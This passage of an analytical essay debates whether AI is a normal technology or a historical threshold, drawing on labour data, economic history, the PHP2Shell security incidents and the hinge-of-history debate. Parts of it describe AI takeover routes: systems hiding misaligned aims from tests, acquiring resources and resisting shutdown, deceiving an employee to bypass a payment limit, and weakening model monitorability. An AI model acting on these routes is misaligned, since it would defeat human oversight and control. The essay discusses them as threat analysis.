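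The evidence that AI caused the decline is weaker for the early part than for the later part. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for other causes, they still found fewer entry-level jobs in exposed occupations, but the drop became notable only in 2024. Stanford HAI reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, while the number of older developers has kept growing. Higher interest rates could explain a general fall in hiring, but they don't obviously explain why the fall is so concentrated among beginners in a field where AI is most useful.

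Data on individual companies seem to show the opposite. Semafor cites a study by the financial software company Ramp in which firms that adopted AI increased their workforce by 10.2 percent over the next two years, and their entry-level staff by even more. But growing firms may be more likely to buy AI. Adopters could also be taking business from competitors, in which case they would hire while their industry shrank. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations since 2024, but no one has shown how much of the 1.5 million is due to it.

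White-collar employment fell while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, and unemployment was 4.3 percent in June. A similar split occurred between 2000 and 2006. American manufacturing lost 3 million jobs, 18 percent of its total, largely because of trade with China and offshoring, yet unemployment in 2006 averaged only 4.6 percent. Many of the people who lost factory jobs retired early, stayed out of work or took lower wages. Unemployment can stay low while one group of workers is seriously harmed, so the current rate doesn't rule out a large effect of AI on office jobs.

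### Which figures could separate the two views?

Most of these numbers fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to try AI quickly and work to change profoundly over the long run, so neither AI use by 62 percent of adults nor a bad market for junior programmers counts against their view. Ordinary economic growth and slow adoption in hospitals and law firms don't count against the threshold view either, because its supporters expect the largest effects to come from AI systems that don't exist yet.

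A more useful trend is the share of working hours in which people use AI, which rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in roughly a year and a half. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half of all hours in about 2034. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5 percent of factory power to half, so AI would be spreading more than twice as fast. If the share instead rises by the same number of points each year, it won't reach half until the 2050s. Both patterns fit the short record so far, but a few more years of data should separate them. Continued growth at the faster pace would be evidence against the view that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

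Time saved per hour of use is another good test, because a large rise would suggest that AI was taking over whole tasks instead of just helping with them. So far the results favour the normal-technology view. In late 2024 workers reported saving about 23 minutes for each hour they used AI. By mid-2026 the figure was about 21 minutes, even though the models had improved enormously. The difference is too small to mean much, and newer users may be less skilled, which could lower the average.

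Employment outside the office could also help show which view is right. So far, other industries have kept adding jobs, as they did when manufacturing shrank. At Newman's tipping point, however, AI would learn the new jobs before displaced workers could. Hiring would then weaken across very different occupations, including those people usually move into after losing their old work, and stay weak even when interest rates fell.

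## Would many parts of society change at once?

People who hold the threshold view expect AI to change work, war, politics, science and private life within the same few decades. That would be harder to manage than the same changes spread over centuries, even if none were very large, because changes that happen together can affect each other. The number of pairs that might interact grows quickly, from 3 with three changes to 45 with ten.

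When many changes happen at once, leaders also have less attention for each. President John F. Kennedy had thirteen days to deal with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His brother Robert, who took part, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote him to show why speed is dangerous. Simultaneous crises have a similar effect, since a president who faced five of them in the same fortnight would have had far less time for each.

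Qureshi (2026) explains in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* why one technology might cause so many changes. Cash machines copied a very small part of human work, so bank tellers could move to other tasks. AI might eventually copy flexible human labour in general. Banks, laboratories, newspapers and governments all depend on that labour, so they would all change for the same reason. The argument is weaker on timing, because a technology can reach each institution in a different decade.

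### What changed after 1800?

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of broad change. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* charts six measures of human life from 1000 BC to AD 2000.

| Measure | What the chart shows | Main weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 25 to 30 years before industry, and about 36 years more by 2000 | A line based on historians' general view stands in for early data |
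| Income per person | $90 to $200 a year until 1800, and $6,539 in 2000 (in 1990 dollars) | Early figures are rough estimates |
| Freedom from extreme poverty | Almost nobody had it before 1800 | Estimates begin in 1820 |
| Energy use per person | A slow rise, then a steep one from just after 1800 | Only the leading regions of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Modern growth makes all earlier differences look tiny | The same regions, with scores based on judgement |
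| Share of people in democracies | 0.69 percent in 1800, then a steep rise | The source has no ratings before 1800, so earlier years count as zero |

All six lines are nearly flat for 2,800 years and bend upward soon after 1800. No earlier event had a comparable effect. Even the Black Death, which Muehlhauser estimates killed nearly a tenth of the world's people, did not permanently change their direction.

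The rise is beyond doubt, but the charts are weaker evidence that everything moved together. The flat part of three charts is largely assumed, so it can't show, for example, health improving while freedom declined. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rely on two of the same series, so their similar conclusion isn't independent support.

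Changes that look simultaneous on a chart of 3,000 years can be far apart on the scale of a human life. Less than a tenth of the rise in income between 1800 and 2000 had happened by 1900, according to Muehlhauser's figures. Research on England published by LSE (2022) found that income per person had improved slightly by 1800, while a broader measure of welfare had not. Both measures improved between 1760 and 1850, but income improved more. The start of farming may have been even more uneven. Cold Takes guesses that farming made life worse for the average person, even though technology slowly advanced.

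### Can one number describe a society?

Muehlhauser took the figures for energy and war from the historian Ian Morris, whose *Social Development* (2010) compares East and West over 16,000 years. Morris defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. He scores it on four traits: energy use per person, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. Each trait is worth up to 250 points, the score given to the leading region in 2000.

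The traits have equal weight on paper but not in practice. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, calculates that energy generally supplies at least 75 percent of the total. An example shows why. Westerners in 2000 used about 230,000 kilocalories a day each, and the largest city had about 26 million people. An ancient empire that used 20,000 kilocalories per person and had a capital of half a million would score

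20,000 ÷ 230,000 × 250 ≈ 22 points for energy

500,000 ÷ 26,000,000 × 250 ≈ 5 points for its city

A rise in Morris's total could therefore come mostly from energy use, so the index is a poor measure of how many parts of society changed. Currie still finds the overall history sound, because city sizes alone show much the same pattern, and errors of 10 percent in the scores hardly alter it.

The Seshat database allows a more direct test. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* to compare 414 societies from 30 places over 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine traits, including population, layers of government, roads and other infrastructure, writing and money. They found that one weighted combination of these traits accounted for 77 percent of the variation between societies. A society with a large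 population usually had most of the other traits too.

The researchers also predicted the traits of societies in one part of the world from patterns found elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the typical result was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where they had eight societies to predict. About 3,700 of the 21,000 data points were missing, and the researchers filled them in with many sets of plausible values. The data stop around the time industry arrived, so they can't show whether industrial change was equally broad.

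*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same data and found that, within the overall rise, societies first grew in size, then developed writing and money, and then grew again. To show how a single combination can hide such a pattern, the paper uses points along a wave that moves steadily to the right. One straight line captures 98 percent of the variation in those points but misses every rise and fall of the wave.

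Upper Egypt finished its initial growth in size around 3600 BC and the phase of writing and money about 1,500 years later, around 2100 BC. Its traits rose together over ten thousand years, but mostly not within any one lifetime. People facing AI need to know what will happen over decades, so the history of early states gives little reason to expect everything to change at once.

Most of this evidence also comes from one database, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative history, lists eight quantitative studies of how complex societies evolved, and six of them use Seshat.

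### Two lives

A long list of changes can still leave daily life recognisable. R Street illustrates this with two invented Americans. Thomas Avery is born in Georgia in 1865. His father ploughs with mules, and his mother cooks over an open fire. He moves to Chicago, works in a meatpacking plant and a steel mill, and becomes an office clerk. By the time he dies in 1945, he has seen electric light, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb. Mary Gonzalez is born in New Jersey in 1945 and dies in 2025. She sees the civil rights movement, the internet and the beginnings of AI, but cars, air travel, high schools, big companies and wage labour are there throughout her life.

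R Street considers the change in Avery's lifetime deeper because it overturned things people had taken for granted. Factories had needed to be near a river, a coalfield or a railway, but electricity and trucks let firms move almost anywhere. Households came to depend on power lines, sewers and trams. Clocks replaced daylight as the guide to the working day, and governments took on pensions, schooling and health care.

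The Black Death had a similarly deep effect in England, where it killed 30 to 50 percent of the population. Lords had assumed that peasants would stay on the land where they were born. With so few workers left, peasants could leave for better pay. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to freeze wages and imprison people who changed jobs, but it failed, and serfdom gradually collapsed.

The two lives illustrate the distinction well, but they are weak evidence because R Street invented them and set both in the United States. Over the same eighty years, society can change much more deeply in one country than in another. A South Korean born in 1945, for example, would have seen a poor farming country become one of the world's richest industrial societies.

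In 2025, R Street found that AI had caused no deep change so far. Most people's days were structured much as before, and governments were doing much the same things. R Street would expect deep change if, for example, people stopped assuming that work needs human judgement.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to force many large decisions on society within a few years of each other. They call these "grand challenges", meaning developments that people could handle well or badly, with lasting results.

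| Challenge | A question it raises |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | How can people control systems that outsmart them? |
| Destructive technologies | What would stop a swarm of armed drones the size of insects? |
| Concentrated power | May a leader command an army of machines that never disobeys? |
| Value lock-in | May one generation use AI to bind all later ones? |
| Digital minds | Can an AI system own property or refuse work? |
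| Space | Who owns the asteroids, and later other star systems? |
| Competitive pressure | How can careful countries avoid losing to reckless ones? |
| Public reasoning | How can people tell good advice from skilled manipulation? |
| Abundance | Who shares in the new wealth? |
| Unknown developments | How can anyone prepare for inventions that nobody has imagined? |

The list depends heavily on their forecast of a century's progress in a decade. Without it, the questions about space would hardly be urgent, but manipulation and cheap drones could become serious problems even at today's pace of progress.

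Some answers to one question about AI make another question harder. Suppose a government decides that AI systems may be conscious and gives them legal rights. If each copy of a system could vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would soon hold most of the votes. Property rights could also make it easier for AI systems to take control. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a system free to pursue its aims openly would have less reason to deceive people. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so a government deciding on AI rights would also have to judge the risk of takeover.

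### How two changes can make each other worse

Taxes and wages are a simpler case. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year. Workers receive 60 and pay 30 percent in tax, while owners of companies and machines receive 40 and pay 15 percent. AI then raises output to 120 but cuts workers' income to 36. The last column shows what happens if the government raises the tax on owners to about 36 percent and gives the extra revenue to workers.

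| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with the higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Wages before tax | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Owners' income before tax | 40 | 84 | 84 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 23.4 | 40.8 |
| Workers' income after tax and payments | 42 | 25.2 | 42 |
| Owners' income after tax | 34 | 71.4 | 54 |

Without the new tax, workers lose 40 percent of their income, and the government collects slightly less than before, even though the economy has grown by a fifth and more people need help. With the tax, workers are as well off as they were, public services keep their funding, and owners still have 54 units, up from 34.

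Getting the government to adopt the new tax would be difficult. Workers have often won such measures partly because they could strike, but a strike achieves little when machines do the work. The automation that creates the need for redistribution therefore also weakens workers' ability to win it. Owners would be 17.4 units better off without the tax, and they would have more money than ever to campaign against it.

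Workers could still vote. Retired people can't strike either, yet in many democracies they have successfully defended their pensions. The danger becomes much greater if a third change also weakens elections. AI could make political manipulation cheap, or it could provide police and soldiers that never refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators have so far needed supporters who could abandon them. A society might cope with any one of lower wages, weaker unions or better propaganda, but not with all three at once.

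One change can also help society handle another. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. They also think AI could help rivals reach agreements and check that each side keeps them. When many parts of society change at once, the outcome is harder to predict, but not necessarily worse.

### What might change first?

If the order of events affects the outcome, it is worth asking what comes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, lists five areas:

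- the economy, through faster growth, better robots or shortages of energy
- science, through faster medical research or the automation of AI research
- knowledge and decisions, through better forecasts or misinformation aimed at individuals
- power, through mass unemployment or tighter central control of armies
- the position of humans, through AI systems that deserve moral concern or that try to take over

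It then describes three paths. In the first, AI changes little until a sudden intelligence explosion, so superintelligence arrives in a world with today's institutions. In the second, AI first speeds up the whole economy. People learn by trial and error to manage capable AI systems, but many lose their jobs and power may shift to new groups. In the third, AI first improves how people find information and reach agreement. This would help with everything that follows, unless the same tools mislead people.

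Forethought doubts the sudden path because technology rarely advances in large jumps. It also thinks people can influence the order of changes by investing in some uses of AI before others. Events up to December 2026 don't clearly match any of the three paths. Growth is ordinary, as on the sudden path, but AI forecasters now perform as well as professionals, which is an early sign of the path that begins with knowledge.

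### Effects outside the economy

AI already affects areas of life that GDP barely measures, and the results are mixed even within a single area. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam in which no one had a chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice and about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without one.

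Doctors may also lose skill when they rely on AI. Software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy helps doctors find more of them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after four Polish clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Doctors were not assigned at random to use the software, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed.

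The evidence on companionship is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports on a study of 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk to it, so lonely people may have talked more.

In politics, AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent for around two months. AI data centres have also become a local political issue. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to them, reported in 2025 that residents and local officials had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of US projects.

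These effects are real and appeared in the same few years, which supports the claim that AI affects many parts of society. None is yet as deep as the changes in Avery's lifetime, and there is little sign that they are making each other worse.

### The case for piecemeal change

People who hold the normal-technology view can accept all of this evidence and still expect society to adapt one part at a time. They can point to the Turkish experiment, where the same underlying model harmed learning in one form but not in another, so the effect depended on a decision that a school or a software company could make. Schools can also learn from each other's mistakes, provided they don't all make the same ones at the same time.

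Institutions also change at different speeds. R Street cites a survey in which 18 percent of American school districts said they had given formal guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year, and another in which 84 percent of teachers said they used it. AI doesn't reach a whole school system at once, since teachers had changed how they worked before most districts had issued formal guidance.

A supporter of the threshold view could reply that uneven changes still accumulate. Courts, schools and hospitals may each adopt AI at their own pace, but they rely on the same taxpayers, the same legislature and often the same few AI models. A fault in one widely used model could affect all of them on the same day. This reply succeeds only if new problems arrive faster than institutions solve old ones. The record so far doesn't show that, though a few years of mostly modest effects can't rule it out.

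Local variety also helps a society recover when an experiment fails. In Wiblin's interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, Morris says that past collapses became larger and more abrupt as societies grew, but that recovery also became faster because some regions always escaped the damage. After the Second World War, for example, Europe and East Asia could rebuild with help from North America, which the fighting had barely touched. Morris thinks the world is now running a single global experiment, with no region outside it. Countries that regulate AI differently from one another and keep some services working without it would preserve part of that protection.

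## Would the transition be destabilising and hard to reverse?

An upheaval can do great harm that people eventually repair, or it can leave them with no means of repairing the damage. Britain recovered from the early Industrial Revolution, but so slowly that many of the people harmed by the upheaval died first.

The economic historian Robert Allen found that between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent, but wages rose by only 12 percent after adjusting for prices, and owners of capital took most of the gain. Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent. If wages had kept pace with output since 1780, they would have been 30 percent higher in 1840 and 11 percent higher in 1900, so most of the gap had closed by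 then.

In Allen's account, the pause ended because of the profits it produced. The new machines made capital scarce and very profitable, and its owners reinvested much of what they earned. By mid-century there was enough capital to equip the growing workforce, and wages began to rise with productivity. Cheaper imported food and stronger trade unions probably helped too.

Britain never went back to weaving by hand. It absorbed the shock of mechanisation in the sense that workers kept some power to improve their position, mainly because factory owners still needed them.

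The opposite of such a recovery is lock-in, which can have ordinary causes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges, the distances between the rails. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them the standard. Every new mile of track and locomotive then made the choice more expensive to change. Railways across the American South still managed a change in 1886, when they moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track in two days to bring it close to the standard gauge. They could do this because they agreed on the change and owned the track. The lock-in that worries people about AI would be worse, because the people who wanted a change would no longer control what they needed to change.

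### Three routes to a change that people can't undo

MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges include takeover by AI systems and takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another route, in which nobody seizes power.

| Step | AI systems escape human control | A small group takes lasting power | People gradually lose influence |
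|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers build capable AI systems whose aims differ from what people intended | A leader or company controls very capable AI that obeys nobody else | Firms and governments replace people with AI to keep up with rivals |
| 2 | Tests fail to reveal the difference | The group replaces soldiers, police and officials with machines | Institutions need people less, so they have less reason to serve them |
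| 3 | People give the systems access to computers, money and equipment | The group seizes power, and nobody whose help it needs can refuse | AI companies use their growing wealth to win laws and attitudes that favour more automation |
| 4 | The systems secure what they need to keep running even if people try to stop them | Machines detect and suppress every revolt | People no longer have the money or political power to reverse the process |

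There is already some evidence for the early steps toward AI systems escaping control. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. It cites recent incidents in which agents did not, including one during the institute's own testing.

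The last step is the weakest, because an AI system that copied itself onto stolen computers would still depend on people for electricity and replacement chips. Robots are far from able to run the whole supply chain. But a system might also survive because switching it off would do too much harm. If it ran hospitals, payrolls and power grids, shutting it down could kill many people. The last step becomes more plausible as people hand over more work to AI.

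A small group seeking lasting power would find it hardest to replace the people who could stop it. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues add that they can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. Replacing them with machines would remove these restraints, but it would take years, and the soldiers and police would see it happening while they were still armed. The group might need to replace only some of them if AI surveillance could find plotters early enough for a small loyal force to stop them.

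Competition between AI developers provides limited protection. In a reply to Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that rivals, especially other countries, can match the best AI systems within months. That would make it hard for one company to stay far enough ahead to take over the world. But it would not help citizens whose own government used its machines against them, because a government doesn't need better AI than other countries to overpower unarmed people at home.

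### Losing influence without a takeover

The argument for the gradual route starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. In the US, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence, as well as voting, has kept governments responsive, and that AI could remove it. They point to states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often give them less say. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still relies on its citizens' work and taxes.

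People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the US economy grew tenfold while consumers' share of spending fell from 70 to 14 percent. Consumers would spend twice as much as before but direct a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that people struggled to afford necessities even as the economy grew.

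The obvious remedy is for the state to tax the new wealth and share it out. Kulveit and colleagues object that people who had lost their economic power would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour, just as AI made it easier for that government to ignore them. This is a good reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but it doesn't make redistribution a mistake, since people with money can defend their rights better than people without it.

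Jedlička questions what is probably the argument's weakest assumption, that people will accept the transition. He objects that feedback in gradual scenarios always makes things worse, whereas in practice people who lose from a technology tend to organise against it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He expects resistance to AI to be stronger because many of the workers under threat are highly skilled. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

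His historical examples also weaken his case, because the machines spread anyway. Later workers gained higher wages mainly because employers needed their labour, and AI might end that need. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 is a better example for him, since it won rules on how studios could use AI, but it worked because studios still needed writers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, before employers and governments can manage without the people resisting. The gradual route requires people to miss that opportunity, and they might, because the early stages could bring cheaper services and higher incomes, and no single step would stand out as the one to resist.

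### Can people keep control without solving alignment?

*Alignment* is the task of giving AI systems aims that match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control without fully solving alignment, because an AI system's power depends on its access and authority as well as its capability.

Suppose a company uses an AI system that can read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments, but the bank releases nothing above $10,000 until an employee approves it on a separate device. A far more intelligent system with the same permissions might prepare payments faster, but it couldn't send a million-dollar payment by itself. Security engineers call giving each program only the access its job requires the principle of least privilege. It works whatever the program's aims are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without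 alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

There are three ways around the limit in this example:

- The AI system could deceive the employee into approving the payment.
- It could find a flaw in the bank's software.
- The company could raise the limit to $10 million because approvals were slowing it down.

In the first two cases, the system uses its capability to gain access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at persuasion. If they are right, deception would be less of a danger, but their forecast could be wrong. The last case requires no misbehaviour by the AI, because people would give up control to avoid the expense of keeping it.

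Control also depends on noticing when something goes wrong. Developers now commonly use a second language model to watch an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block harmful actions before they take effect. Taylor and colleagues studied models that companies had not yet released and found in December 2026 that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

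The finding doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a limit on payments works whether or not anyone is monitoring the agent. Their argument holds up well for narrow jobs like this one. It is weaker for an agent that writes a company's software or manages its network, because such an agent needs wide access to be useful, and its owner has to rely more on monitoring. Controlling those agents looks harder at the end of 2026 than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025.

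Perfect control over AI systems would block only one of the three routes. A ruler who wanted an army of machines would need them to obey, so better control would help the ruler. People could also gradually lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### The software flaws of 2026

Software security is a test of how well society absorbs a shock from AI, because AI has made flaws in programs easier to find. According to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), flaws discovered with AI caused so much alarm in October 2026 that the month became known as "Black October".

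The biggest alarm concerned PHP, a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in the language in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to work out how, and reported its findings to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The attack, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a website's server without logging in.

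The foundation released patches on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to October 17 and says that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported the next day that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

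Jedlička argues that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI itself does, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it is about to fail. Japanese banks briefly went offline because of such fear. The disruption was mild, and closing may well have been sensible.

By October 26 one set of decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys he had set up to be easy to attack. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, although one could have gone unreported. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

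Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. The absence of mass break-ins doesn't show that it did, because the alarm led many people to install the repairs. Luck also helped, since the attack was hard to carry out reliably on ordinary servers, at least at first. The head of Trail of Bits, another security firm, said his company had built a version that worked on standard set-ups, but it kept that version private. A criminal group with the same tool a week earlier might have caused far more damage.

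The repair effort was much less impressive than the outcome. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem long before the public did. The PHP project has only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Many website operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the repair (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). A month later, researchers disclosed a related flaw that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026).

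Maintainers have limited time, so they leave bugs alone when an attack looks impractical. PHP2Shell also showed that a judgement that was right at the time may be wrong two years later, because AI has become better at finding attacks. Other projects probably have many old bugs that their maintainers set aside for the same reason.

Kapoor and Narayanan think society can absorb this kind of shock because it has done so before. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and releasing fixes faster. Programs that find flaws at a scale no person could match have been free to use for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

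The events of October 2026 broadly support Kapoor and Narayanan, since the internet kept working and the damage was repairable. These events are evidence about shocks, but they are weak evidence about lock-in, because the people repairing the software never lost control of it. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to be smooth, and they single out schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. A large software company can use AI to find its own flaws and fix them within days, but a small hospital running an unsupported version of PHP may have no repair to install.

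## Is it a mistake to think we live at a turning point?

People in many periods have believed they were living through a change nobody could reverse, and most of them were wrong. In the third century BC Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, urged him to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Early Christians, Protestant reformers and people who lived through the world wars could have made similar claims. If so many generations had good reasons to think their own time was special, the same belief in 2026 is weak evidence that AI is a threshold.

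The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, turns this into a sum. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years, of which 250,000 have passed. Someone who lives to 100 is alive for

100 ÷ 300,000 = 1/3,000

of that time, or about 0.03 percent. (He writes 0.33 percent, which makes his own case look ten times weaker than it is.) He doesn't rule out that we live in a special time, but he thinks the claim needs extraordinary evidence, because the odds are against it and because people naturally overrate their own importance.

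### Counting years, people or inventions

Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that the 1 in 3,000 figure is right only for events equally likely in every year. He distinguishes three kinds of event.

| What makes the event more likely | Example | Chance that the biggest so far falls in a present lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| More time | An asteroid strike | 0.03 percent |
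| More people | The birth of the greatest playwright | 7 percent |
| More technical and economic progress | The most important invention | About 15 percent |

The 7 percent is the share of all people who have ever lived who are alive now. For the last row, Alexander notes that world output has grown from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion in deBoer's lifetime. He measures progress in logarithms, so raising a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 counts for far more than raising it from 10,000 to 10,100. On that scale, he estimates that 20 percent of all growth in output and 15 percent of all growth in productivity happened after deBoer was born. Changes as large as farming or industry have happened twice, so he doubles the 15 percent to get about a 30 percent chance of another in a given lifetime.

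The 20 percent is probably too high. On Hanson's estimates, output has doubled about 15 times in the past 300,000 years. A tripling is 1.6 doublings, so deBoer's lifetime would account for about a tenth of the growth. The 30 percent also relies on only two past cases. But even a much lower figure would be hundreds of times higher than 1 in 3,000, and Alexander is right that inventions aren't spread evenly over time. People had no weapons that could destroy humanity in 184,500 BC, but they arguably came closest to doing so in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack.

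deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answers that by this reasoning people in the 1810s or the 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. That is true, but those people were living through industrialisation, one of the two changes on Alexander's list, so they would have been right.

His other answer is that change has slowed, as R Street's two invented lives also suggest. Between 1910 and 1960, the share of American babies who died in their first year fell from about 15 percent to 2.6 percent. By 2010 it had fallen to 0.6 percent, a much smaller drop. This is a good reason not to assume that progress always speeds up. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people who expect a threshold think AI will end the slowdown.

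### The most influential people ever

Alexander's figures compare the present only with the past. Some versions of the threshold view also compare it with the whole future. Karnofsky, for example, suggests that this century could settle which values prevail for billions of years. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such a time "the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill argues that we probably are not. He later co-wrote the case for a century of progress in a decade, but the two positions are compatible because the earlier paper is about influence, which he defines as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given sum now instead of investing it.

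MacAskill starts from a simple rule. Without other information, your chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. Similarly, if 100 trillion people are still to be born, the chance of being among the million most influential is

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

If humanity settles even a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, there could be a trillion trillion people, and the chance of living at a turning point would be about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

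Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect order, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that people who conclude they are at the hinge of history should likewise suspect their own reasoning. They see present events more vividly than future ones, and some of them, including him, have a motive to exaggerate because they want the world to worry more about extinction.

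His example of the first bias is Li Si, who fits it awkwardly. Li Si was wrong that the moment was unique but right that it was important, since Qin did unify China and the idea of a single Chinese empire lasted for two thousand years.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and did not know how to help people in the distant future, so they would have done more good by leaving money to us. By the same logic, we should leave money to people who will know more than we do. This works only if those people are still free to act on what they know, and a lock-in would prevent that.

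### Ord's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to an earlier version of the argument, MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, in a comment on the post. He wrote that MacAskill should not have spread the odds of a turning point evenly over all future centuries, because extinction or permanent lock-in would prevent later ones. If the risk is the same in every century that humanity reaches, the event is more likely to come in an early century than in a late one, because humanity may never reach the late one.

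When nobody knows the risk, Ord uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something hasn't happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Ord assumes humans have existed for 2,000 centuries, which gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of a pivotal event in the next century. With 3,000 centuries, the chance would be 1 in 3,002, almost exactly deBoer's figure. Ord gets a much higher number by measuring history in lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century is equivalent to about a twentieth of history so far, and the chance rises to about 1 in 20.

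MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule depends too much on when one starts counting. Starting from the Industrial Revolution, two centuries ago, would give a chance of 1 in 4. He added that the first person would have had to assume a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person in history. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. Another awkward consequence is that someone who applied the rule at the start of human history would have given only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a pivotal event.

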